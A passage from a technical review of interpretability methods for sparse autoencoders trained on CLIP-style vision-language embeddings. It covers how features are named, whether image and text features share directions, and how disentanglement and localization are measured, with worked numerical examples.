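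| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with category names, no classifier training | 59.6% | 38.7% | 75.6% | 41.6% |
| Best of four earlier concept-based methods | 72.2% | 52.7% | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Rao and colleagues | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Linear classifier on the full embedding | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |

The classifier does nearly as well as one with access to the full embedding, and it uses the same features for all four datasets. Neither result is evidence that the features' names are correct, because shuffling the names among the features would leave every prediction unchanged.

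A further experiment did depend on the names. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs that always showed land birds on land and water birds on water, and kept only five features for each class. They removed every feature, such as "forest" or "beach", that wasn't named after a kind of bird, leaving "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks". Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. When they removed the bird features instead, both accuracies fell below 29%. The names of these ten features must therefore have been largely right.

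"Sparrow" and "gull" are still fairly coarse. Rao and colleagues found no very fine-grained concepts, such as the body parts of birds, and suggest training on a much larger collection of images.

### Matching activations with words

A neuron inside an ordinary image classifier has no direction in CLIP's space, so the nearest-word method can't name it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses only the neuron's activations. It runs a collection of unlabelled images through the network and records how strongly each image activates the neuron. CLIP computes the similarity between every image and every word on a list. The neuron gets the word that best fits the images that activate it. The same procedure works for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

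The obvious score is the cosine between the neuron's activations and the word's similarities over all the images, but it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred score for word $v$ and neuron $j$ is

$$s(v,j)=\sum_i\log\Big(1-m_{ij}\big(1-p(v\mid x_i)\big)\Big)-\lambda\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v\mid x_i)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the word for image $x_i$, out of all the words in the list. The weight $m_{ij}$ is the confidence that the image is an example of what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most strongly activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The last term penalises words that fit the examples of many neurons. In it, $p(v)$ is the word's average fit over all neurons in the layer, and $\lambda=1$.

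Suppose a neuron has two example images, both with a weight of 1. For each image, CLIP gives "bird" a probability of 0.5 and "eagle" a probability of 0.4. Multiplying across the two images gives 0.25 for "bird" and 0.16 for "eagle", so "bird" fits better. But if many other neurons in the layer respond to birds, $p(v)$ might be 0.10 for "bird" and 0.02 for "eagle". The scores are then $\log(0.25/0.10)\approx 0.9$ for "bird" and $\log(0.16/0.02)\approx 2.1$ for "eagle", so the neuron gets the more specific name, "eagle".

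Weights below 1 limit how much a misleading image can lower a word's score. If a word has a probability near zero for the hundredth image, that image lowers the score by about 3.5. With a weight of 1, it could rule the word out completely.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct names are the category names. It chose the right name out of 1,000 for 95.0% of the neurons, compared with 15.9% for the cosine score. Accuracy fell to 46.2% when the images were small pictures from CIFAR100. Output neurons are an easy case because training gives each one a single category to detect. Among 500 randomly chosen neurons, the names were a good match for 65.5% on average.

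The CIFAR100 pictures include no birds, yet the method found the right species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons. It correctly named one neuron "little blue heron" from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. A name can be right even if the images in a collection that activate the neuron most strongly don't show the concept, so a person who checks names against those images may reject a correct one.

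### Written descriptions

A multimodal model can write a description of a feature from the images that activate it most strongly, instead of choosing a name from a list. An early system, MILAN, was trained on descriptions that people had written for the images that activate a neuron. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong.

Newer multimodal models don't need such training data, but they still have difficulty summarising a set of images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that direct descriptions of a feature were often poor. They instead had Qwen3-VL describe the images, masked to show the active regions, and then had a separate language model work out what the descriptions had in common. They developed this method for a text-generating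 model, but it requires only images and activations, so it could also describe the features of a dual encoder.

A fluent description may fit the twelve images given to the model and little else. A stricter test uses the description to predict which new images will activate the feature, then compares the predictions with the real activations. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 new images, all of eagles. The description "bird" might fit 1,000 images, including all 100 that activate the feature, but then only 10% of its predictions are correct. "Eagle in flight" might fit 40 images, all among the 100, so its predictions are correct but it misses 60% of the images that activate the feature. Of the three descriptions "bird", "eagle in flight" and "eagle", only "eagle" does well on both measures.

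The inactive images need to include close alternatives. If the only other images show rooms and cars, the description "bird" will predict activation as well as "eagle". This test can also detect absorption, because the description "bird" would wrongly predict activation for the eagles that a "bird" feature misses.

### Typical errors

A feature can be wrongly named after the surroundings of the object it detects. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to licence plates but is named "car", because nearly every photograph of a licence plate also shows a car. CLIP-Dissect is prone to this error because it compares words with whole images. To avoid it, Benou and Riklin Raviv compare the feature's activation on each image patch with that patch's similarity to each word.

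Specific features often get general names. One version of MILAN labelled a neuron for buses "vehicles". In Rao and colleagues' dictionary, two features shared the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding both phrases to the word list gave each feature the right name. Anyone who saw only the original names might have mistaken the two features for duplicates and merged them.

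When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a prominent arch bridge, and Lisbon has a prominent suspension bridge. The nearest-word method always returns a word, so if the right one is missing, the feature gets a plausible but wrong name. Requiring a minimum cosine would filter out some of these names but leave more features unnamed.

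Any single label for a polysemantic feature is incomplete. The name "pool", for example, would hide the two meanings of Grandien and colleagues' feature that covers both swimming pools and billiard tables. Oikarinen and Weng add that a neuron may respond to different things at different activation levels. If a feature is active on 10,000 images, naming it from the 100 that activate it most strongly ignores the other 99%.

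### Do image and text features share directions?

Nearest-word naming assumes that a concept has roughly the same direction in images and in text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, examined this for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions and gave each feature a modality score:

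$$\text{score}_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_j]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_j]}$$

A feature that only images activate scores 1, one that only texts activate scores 0, and one that both activate equally scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, and some models also had a smaller group near 0.5. Weighting features by their average activation made the split even clearer, with almost all of the activation belonging to features for a single modality. This weighting matters because a few features account for most of the activation. In one SigLIP2 dictionary, 512 of the 4,096 features had about 99% of the total.

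The directions themselves are less divided by modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier to separate images from texts. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although those of the most active features often separated the two almost perfectly. A nearly neutral direction can still belong to a single-modality feature because the autoencoder activates a feature only above a cutoff. If photographs of eagles typically reach 0.30 along a direction, captions about eagles reach 0.20, and the cutoff is 0.25, only the photographs activate the feature.

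Image features can also be linked to text features. Papadimitriou and colleagues' bridge score is high when an image feature and a text feature have similar directions and activate together on matching images and captions. In one example, an image feature for surfboards is linked to several text features for related captions. Such links could help name image features, because the captions that activate the linked text features describe what the images show.

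Without these links, single-modality features can get absurd names. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) trained a classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings and checked which named features contributed most. With an ordinary autoencoder, the names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron".

Their solution trains on pairs of an image and its caption, with activations $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and adds a penalty proportional to

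$$\sum_j\sqrt{z_j^2+w_j^2}$$

If the image and the caption each activate the same feature with a strength of 1, the sum is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, compared with 2 if they activate two different features. Training favours shared features because they give the smaller sum. It also masks the same random set of features for both, so both can use only the remaining ones. The names for the blonde-hair classifier then included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which suggest that the classifier partly relies on gender.

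Kaushik and colleagues measured how well the features agree across modalities by matching images to category names using only the feature activations. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.2% on CIFAR10 and from 30.3% to 37.3% on ImageNet. The original embeddings reach 91.6% and 68.6%, so the features still lack much of the agreement on ImageNet's finer categories.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that the split is largely a product of the training method. They trained an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, adding a small reward for similar activations on matching images and captions. Most features then responded to both images and text, while a few very active ones responded to only one and accounted for the modality gap. Reconstruction hardly changed, with explained variance falling from 85.9% to 83.7% for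 the smaller CLIP model.

The reward favours shared features, so finding them is not surprising. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore tested both autoencoders on synthetic embeddings with known concepts. When images and texts had identical directions for shared concepts, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 for matching the true activations and the modified one scored 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward didn't seem to create false shared features. These results support their argument, although 0.52 is still a modest score.

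They also removed the single-modality features and measured the loss in matching images to captions. With the modified autoencoder, the loss was about 0.02 or less for five of the six models, but 0.13 for the smaller CLIP model. At least in that model, some shared meaning still seems to lie in features that respond to only one modality.

*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of concepts for images and text without requiring a concept to have the same direction in both. Its encoder computes activations from distances. Two embeddings that are close together have nearly the same distance to any third point, so an image and a matching caption activate similar features once the method has aligned their embeddings. Separate decoders then rebuild the image and text embeddings, which gives each feature one direction for images and another for text. Shen and colleagues report that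 aligning images and text through these concepts improves CLIP's classification and reduces hallucinations (mentions of things that aren't in the image) in models such as LLaVA. But the design assumes shared concepts, so its success is weak evidence that the original model shares concepts between images and text. A sensible way to name such a feature would be to find the word nearest its text direction, since its image direction may lie closer to an unrelated word.

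## How is disentanglement measured, and can the measures be trusted?

A feature can have a fitting name and still respond to several concepts, or to only some examples of one. A dictionary has thousands of features, so researchers need scores they can compute automatically. They also need to check that a high score indicates disentanglement.

### Measures that need known factors

The classical measures come from research on variational autoencoders, which mostly used computer-generated images. Researchers who generate the images know every factor that varies, such as an object's shape, colour and position.

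One of these measures, DCI, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, researchers train a model to predict each factor from the features, and record how much each feature contributes to each prediction. Let $p_{jk}$ be the share of feature $j$'s contributions that goes to factor $k$, out of $K$ factors. The disentanglement of the feature is

$$D_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{jk}\log_K p_{jk}$$

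This is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor across the features, and it is high when one feature is enough to predict the factor. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

The mutual information gap compares the two features that carry the most information about a factor:

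$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here $I(z_{(1)};v_k)$ and $I(z_{(2)};v_k)$ are the highest and second-highest mutual information between any feature and factor $v_k$. The factor's entropy, $H(v_k)$, is the most information a feature could carry about it.

Either calculation is rarely possible on natural images, because nobody has a complete list of what varies in them. CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, has labels for 312 attributes, but not for the lighting or everything in the background. The factors also don't vary independently. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a white head and a yellow beak, the other half show neither, and the dictionary has a perfect feature for each property. Both features then have a mutual information of $\log 2$ with "white head", so the gap is zero, the worst possible score, even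 though the features are perfectly separated. The gap would also be zero if the dictionary had two identical features for "white head".

Newer measures therefore test something easier, such as whether the images that activate a feature look alike or whether the feature agrees with human labels. (DEAL has a disentanglability score of its own, but it applies to heat maps.)

### The monosemanticity score

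*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced a score that needs no labels. If a feature responds to one concept, the images that activate it should be similar to each other. The score is their average similarity, with more weight for images that activate the feature strongly:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

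The activations $\tilde a_n$ are rescaled so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ from a separate encoder, usually DINOv2.

Suppose a feature is active on only three images: an eagle with an activation of 1, another eagle with 0.8, and a white van with 0.5. All other images have an activation of 0, so they add nothing to either sum. The two eagle images have a similarity of 0.7, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the van image.

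| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle and eagle | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| First eagle and van | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second eagle and van | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The score is $0.65/1.7\approx 0.38$. If the van's activation were only 0.1, the score would be 0.59, and without the van it would be 0.7.

The researchers applied the score to a large CLIP model. The best coordinate of its 768-dimensional image embedding scored only 0.01. The features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same embeddings scored much higher:

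| Features in dictionary | Best, BatchTopK | Best, Matryoshka | Average, BatchTopK | Average, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3,072 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

About 90% of the Matryoshka features score higher than the original coordinates even when there are no more features than embedding dimensions, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. The best score rises with dictionary size, but the best of 49,152 features would tend to score higher than the best of 768 even if the features were no better on average. A feature that is active on just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

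The comparison with the original coordinates is partly a comparison of sparse units with dense ones. If 1% of images show eagles, and a coordinate has a rescaled activation of 1 on those images and 0.5 on all others, pairs of eagle images get only 0.04% of the total weight. The score would then hardly exceed the average similarity of random images, even though the coordinate's strongest examples are all eagles. This is probably why nearly all the original coordinates scored about 0.0135.

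To see whether people agree with the score, the researchers showed annotators the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. They collected three answers per pair, and the majority answer agreed with the score for 82.8% of the 1,000 pairs. Agreement was 56.6%, not much better than chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

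The overall figure weights all score differences from 0 to 0.9 equally. In real dictionaries, most features have low scores, so two randomly chosen features usually have similar scores. For differences between 0.1 and 0.3, agreement was about 66% to 71%. The study supports using the score to tell clearly good features from clearly bad ones, but gives weaker support for using it to rank typical features.

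Image similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether a feature represents a single concept. A feature for "yellow" might respond to bananas, taxis and beaks, and would score low even though it represents one property. A feature that merges "white head" and "yellow beak" would score high because it is active only on eagles. In a test on photographs of plant and animal species, the average score in a nested dictionary rose from 0.06 for the most general group of features to 0.24 for the most specific. The score favours narrow categories, which is a disadvantage when looking for attributes.

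### Coherence without a second encoder

The monosemanticity score also depends on the encoder used to measure image similarity. Replacing DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model raised the average score from 0.01 to 0.48 for the original coordinates and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the 3,072 Matryoshka features, because CLIP places all images closer together.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found the same pattern with three encoders. The average cosine between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, and the monosemanticity scores followed the same order. Their alternative, published in July 2026, uses only the dictionary itself. It counts a feature as active on an image if its activation is above the feature's average in the training data. For each pair of images that activate the feature, it then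 compares the sets $B_n$ and $B_m$ of all features active on them:

$$\text{coherence}=\text{average over pairs of }\;\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}$$

If one eagle photograph activates "white head", "yellow beak", "branch" and "sky", and another activates "white head", "yellow beak" and "water", they share two of the five features, so the pair scores 0.4.

For dictionaries trained on DINOv3, the rank correlation with the monosemanticity score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. The correlation varied more for CLIP, which fits the explanation that CLIP's geometry distorts the older score.

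The new measure removes the second encoder but relies on co-occurrence. Filus and Pokuciński reason that a feature for bird wings should often be active together with features for beaks and feathers. That is true, but the measure then favors concepts that tend to appear with the same other concepts, so "yellow" would again score low. A dictionary made up of copies of a single feature would even score a perfect 1, because every image that activates one copy activates them all.

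### Matching features to labelled attributes

Klotz and colleagues use human labels instead. They treat a feature as a yes-or-no detector that is on whenever its activation is above zero, and compare it with the labels for each attribute. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's active images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. The two combine into

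$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Precision and recall count equally when $\beta=1$, and precision counts more when $\beta=0.5$. The simplest matching pairs each attribute with the feature that has the highest $F_1$ for that attribute.

This fails when the dictionary has split a concept. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show a bird with a striped belly. Feature A is active on ten of the 20, all sparrows, and on no other photographs. Feature B is active on eight of the other ten, all hawks, and on two photographs of birds with plain bellies. Feature C responds to stripes anywhere, so it is active on all 20 and on 18 photographs of birds with stripes only on their wings or backs.

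| Feature | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: striped bellies of sparrows | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B: striped bellies of hawks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| C: stripes anywhere | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

One-to-one matching picks C, which has an $F_1$ of 0.69. The many-to-one procedure builds a group by adding one feature at a time, by default the one with the highest $F_{0.5}$. It starts with A, sets aside the ten photographs that A covers, and adds B, the best match for the remaining ten. The group counts as active if any of its features is active, so A and B together cover 18 of the 20 photographs with two false alarms, giving a joint $F_1$ of 0.9. Adding C would lower it to 0.67, so the procedure stops.

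Klotz and colleagues motivate the procedure with a different split of "striped belly", into one feature for stripes and one for the belly region. Joining features with "or" doesn't solve this case. Suppose feature D is active on the 70 photographs that show the belly, including all 20 striped bellies and 12 of the 18 birds with stripes elsewhere. "C or D" covers 76 photographs and has an $F_1$ of 0.42, worse than C alone. "C and D" covers 32 and has an $F_1$ of 0.77, but it still includes the 12 birds with striped wings and plain bellies. This is the binding problem again, because an image can contain stripes and a belly without the belly being striped.

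The step-by-step procedure beat one-to-one matching for all four types of autoencoder in the study. When it could use up to 20 features per attribute, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five. Picking the features with the best individual scores worked much worse, because those features tend to be redundant or to add false positives. For one Matryoshka dictionary trained on photographs of everyday scenes, the score fell to 0.08 with ten features picked this way, but stayed at 0.34 with the step-by-step procedure.

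The final matching score is the average $F_1$ over all attributes. To correct for chance matches, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Labels limit what this measure can detect. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched features showed birds with orange on their undersides. The features apparently captured the colour but not its location on the bird. For "purple underparts", which few birds have, none of the top four images was correct. Some labels were also wrong, including one for a striped breast.

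### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute without representing it. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched the label "sports ball", but its four strongest images all showed tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. To test whether the feature represents balls or tennis, one needs an image of a tennis match with only the ball missing.

The researchers used an image-editing model to build two collections of such pairs. In synCUB, each of 2,933 pairs shows the same bird before and after one attribute is changed, for example from a solid to a striped belly. The model uses a reference photograph as a guide to the new attribute, and the bird's pose and the background should stay the same. In synCOCO, each of 2,534 pairs shows an everyday scene before and after one kind of object is removed, such as all the umbrellas.

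The edits often failed. People checked every synCOCO pair and rejected 36% of those that an automatic classifier had accepted, mostly because part of the object remained. For synCUB, they reviewed only the pairs the classifier flagged. They rejected about 11% of unflagged pairs in a later blind check, so a similar share of the collection may contain faulty edits.

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to the edit. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the group of features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and let $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active before and after the edit, and 0 otherwise. The response for one pair is

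$$\delta_{\text{add}}=\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}\hat z_i-\max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}}z_i$$

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The response $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same quantity for the attribute that the edit removes. Averaging both over all pairs gives

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. If the "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 40 pairs and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.85. A perfect score would be 2. For synCOCO, which only removes objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero and the maximum is 1, so scores on the two collections aren't directly comparable.

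The formula does not account for what happens to other attributes, so a group that reacts to almost any edit in the right direction could still score well. The researchers therefore checked separately how often the groups for untouched attributes changed state, which happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They regard both rates as low, but on synCUB's fine-grained bird attributes, about one in five groups changed when it should not have. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, and some from features that belong to several groups.

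### Trained, untrained and random

An autoencoder with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learned concepts should give it a low score. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with completely random activations:

| Measure | Response to untrained weights or random activations |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score, averaged over features | Little change on birds or everyday scenes |
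| Feature monosemanticity score, which uses labels | Little change on birds, but a difference on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after encoding | Fell for random activations but rose for untrained weights |
| Matching score | Clear drop in both cases |
| TAPAScore | Fell to nearly zero in both cases |

Features with untrained weights can score well on measures of similarity or of preserved neighbourhoods because similar images tend to activate the same random features. This happens because two similar embeddings have similar dot products with any direction, even a random one.

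Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over a whole dictionary, but they acknowledge that it is meant to rate single features, which is a reasonable defence of the score. The average includes thousands of mediocre features and can hide a few excellent ones. The human study tested pairs of features and found good agreement when the scores were far apart. The score can therefore be used to pick out promising features from a dictionary, but its average is poor evidence that one autoencoder is better than another.

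### Dictionary size and the gap to supervised probes

The choice of measure affects which dictionary looks best. On bird photographs, the matching score was highest with small dictionaries for BatchTopK and Matryoshka and with a larger one for TopK, although the features of large TopK dictionaries often failed to respond to edits. For JumpReLU, the score rose steadily from 256 to 4,096 features. On everyday scenes, the matching score rose with dictionary size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. For TopK and BatchTopK, TAPAScore rose up to about the same point and then fell. For JumpReLU it fell only at 4,096 features, and for Matryoshka it started lower but kept improving up to 2,048.

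Across all configurations, autoencoders with better matching scores tended to have better TAPAScores on birds. On everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero for many-to-one matching and negative for one-to-one matching. A good match to labels therefore can't replace the test with edited images. The drop for large dictionaries was milder with DINOv2 embeddings than with CLIP's, so the best dictionary size for one encoder can't be assumed to be best for another.

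To estimate an upper limit, the researchers trained a linear probe for each attribute directly on the embeddings, using the human labels. On the bird photographs, every CLIP autoencoder scored well below the probes. This is partly because a probe can use all the dimensions at once and learns from the same labels that the test uses. But the embeddings evidently contain information about the attributes that groups of up to three features don't recover, so the lack of a matching feature is only weak evidence that CLIP doesn't represent an attribute.

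### Random baselines in language models

Researchers who study language models have tested their measures more severely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with dictionary size and sparsity set to match the data.

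When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a close match, while TopK found 99.9% of the features. When some directions were much rarer than others, as real concepts are, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right concepts, especially the rare ones.

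Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. They froze the feature directions in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as full training. It explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%, and a language model could predict when its features would be active with 88% accuracy instead of 90%. With completely fixed directions, the single best feature for a concept still detected it with 70% accuracy, the same as after full training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, because among tens of thousands some will fit a given concept by chance.

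A "soft-frozen" direction can still learn a lot, so it is not the same as a random one. If its cosine with its starting point is 0.8, it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. The versions with fully fixed parts explained only 58% and 60% of the variance and did clearly worse on some other tests. The experiment shows that common measures barely change when learning is severely restricted. The researchers present this as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

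The control that Klotz and colleagues used was easier to pass because no part of its autoencoder had been trained. It is an open question whether the matching score and TAPAScore could also distinguish a trained CLIP autoencoder from a soft-frozen one.

### Noise and misleading rankings

Even a valid measure can be too noisy to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. It repeats each evaluation with different random seeds, compares three of the measures with ground truth on artificial data, and tracks the scores during training.

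Two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. The first removes the features most important for detecting one class and checks whether detectors for related classes still work. The second tests whether removing the features for an irrelevant attribute makes a biased classifier less biased. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training progressed, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. On artificial data, the spurious-correlation test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of ten features. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

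The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few features. This version uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, and its score varied by only about 0.2% between repeated evaluations. But even this measure was poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and on many measures a different variant scored best with each seed. Rankings from different measures correlated moderately for very different autoencoders (average rank correlation 0.44) but hardly at all for similar ones (0.08).

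These numbers come from language models and may not hold for CLIP, but the same checks apply. A difference between two CLIP autoencoder designs means little unless it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same design. Tests on one collection of bird images and one of everyday scenes are also a narrow basis for general advice about dictionary size.

### What each measure assumes

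| Measure | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Embeddings | A sparse dictionary that rebuilds embeddings well contains the true concepts |
| DCI and mutual information gap | The value of every factor in every image | Factors vary independently, and each has one feature |
| Monosemanticity score | A separate image encoder | Images that share a concept are similar overall |
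| Activation coherence | The dictionary's own activations | Images that share a concept also share other features |
| Matching score | Labelled attributes | The labels are right, and an attribute is present if any matched feature is active |
| TAPAScore | Labels and edited image pairs | The matching is right, and each edit changes only one thing |

The earlier example feature, which merges "white head" with "yellow beak", is active only on eagles, so its monosemanticity score and coherence are high. If nearly every white-headed bird in the collection has a yellow beak, the feature also matches both labels well. An edit that turns the beak grey and leaves the head white can expose the merger. If the feature stays active despite the missing yellow beak, TAPAScore falls. If it switches off, TAPAScore counts the response as correct, and the error appears only in the separate check on untouched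 attributes, because the head is still white.

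## How can one tell whether a concept was located correctly?

The measures so far test which images a feature is active on, but not where in an image it is active. A feature for "yellow beak" could be active on the right photographs while its heat map covers the sky. Checking the map requires either a person's outline of the beak or a way to test the map against the model.

### What people have outlined

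Network Dissection, a method from 2017, started the practice of matching units to outlined regions. It compared the activations of each unit in an image classifier with masks marking every pixel of an object or part, and named the unit after the concept whose masks matched best. Current tests do much the same with newer datasets.

CUB-Part and PartImageNet include masks for object parts. Li and colleagues used 299 bird photographs from CUB-Part, with ten parts such as the head and the beak, and 24,000 photographs from PartImageNet, with 40 parts. PartImageNet sorts its categories into 11 broad groups, each with a fixed list of parts. For birds, Benou and Riklin Raviv list the parts as head, body, wing, foot and tail, so the beak has no mask of its own. If the head fills five patches and the beak fills two of them, a perfect map of the beak has an IoU of only 0.4 with the head mask.

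COCO-Stuff has masks for whole objects and for "stuff" without a definite shape, such as grass and sky. ADE20K covers entire scenes. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,545 object classes and 330 part classes in ADE20K, but tests often use a version with 150 categories. None of the four datasets has separate masks for colours or textures.

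### Overlap, thresholds and single points

The IoU depends on the threshold. Suppose the eagle's beak fills 2 of 49 patches, and the map for "yellow beak" is highest on one beak patch, second highest on the forehead and third highest on the other beak patch. A threshold that keeps the top three patches gives an IoU of 0.67, while one that keeps the top ten gives 0.2.

The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, so there is no need to choose one. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the true region, and recall is the share of the true region that the map highlights. In the example, precision is 1 when the map highlights half the beak and 0.67 when it highlights all of it, so the area under the curve is about 0.83.

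A random map scores about the region's share of the image, which is 0.04 for this beak but 0.5 for a lake that fills half the photograph. *ConceptScope* (2025), which used this measure on 2,000 ADE20K images, found that its features did particularly well on large regions such as lakes, but part of that advantage comes from the measure. The paper matched features to categories on separate training images, which was a useful precaution.

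In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the true region. This needs no threshold and is easy to understand, but it ignores the rest of the map. If the concept is "beak", a map that covers the whole eagle still scores a hit as long as it peaks on the beak.

### Locality, consistency and impurity

A dictionary has thousands of features, and nobody knows in advance which feature should match which mask. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three measures. It enlarges each feature's heat map to the size of the image and keeps, as its mask, the highest-valued pixels that together hold 90% of the activation. A map with a clear peak can still get a large mask if it has weak activation elsewhere.

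Locality measures whether any feature covers the labelled region:

$$\text{locality}=\underset{l}{\text{mean}}\;\;\underset{x\,\in\,X_l}{\text{mean}}\;\;\max_{c}\;\text{IoU}(c,l,x)$$

Here $l$ runs over the labels, $x$ over the set $X_l$ of images that contain label $l$, and $c$ over the features. The maximum is inside the mean over images, so a different feature can represent the beak in every photograph. Consistency requires the same feature throughout:

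$$\text{consistency}=\underset{l}{\text{mean}}\;\;\max_{c}\;\;\underset{x\,\in\,X_{l,c}}{\text{mean}}\;\text{IoU}(c,l,x)$$

The set $X_{l,c}$ contains every image where the label or the feature is present. An image with only one of them counts as 0.

Suppose feature 12 covers the beak in one photograph with an IoU of 0.6 and is inactive in a second, while feature 40 is inactive in the first and covers the beak in the second with the same IoU. Locality for "beak" is 0.6, but consistency is 0.3. If each feature is also active on one photograph without a beak, consistency falls to 0.2 and locality stays the same.

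Impurity measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different labels. If $p_l$ is the share of its activation inside label $l$, the impurity on one image is

$$H=-\sum_l p_l\log p_l$$

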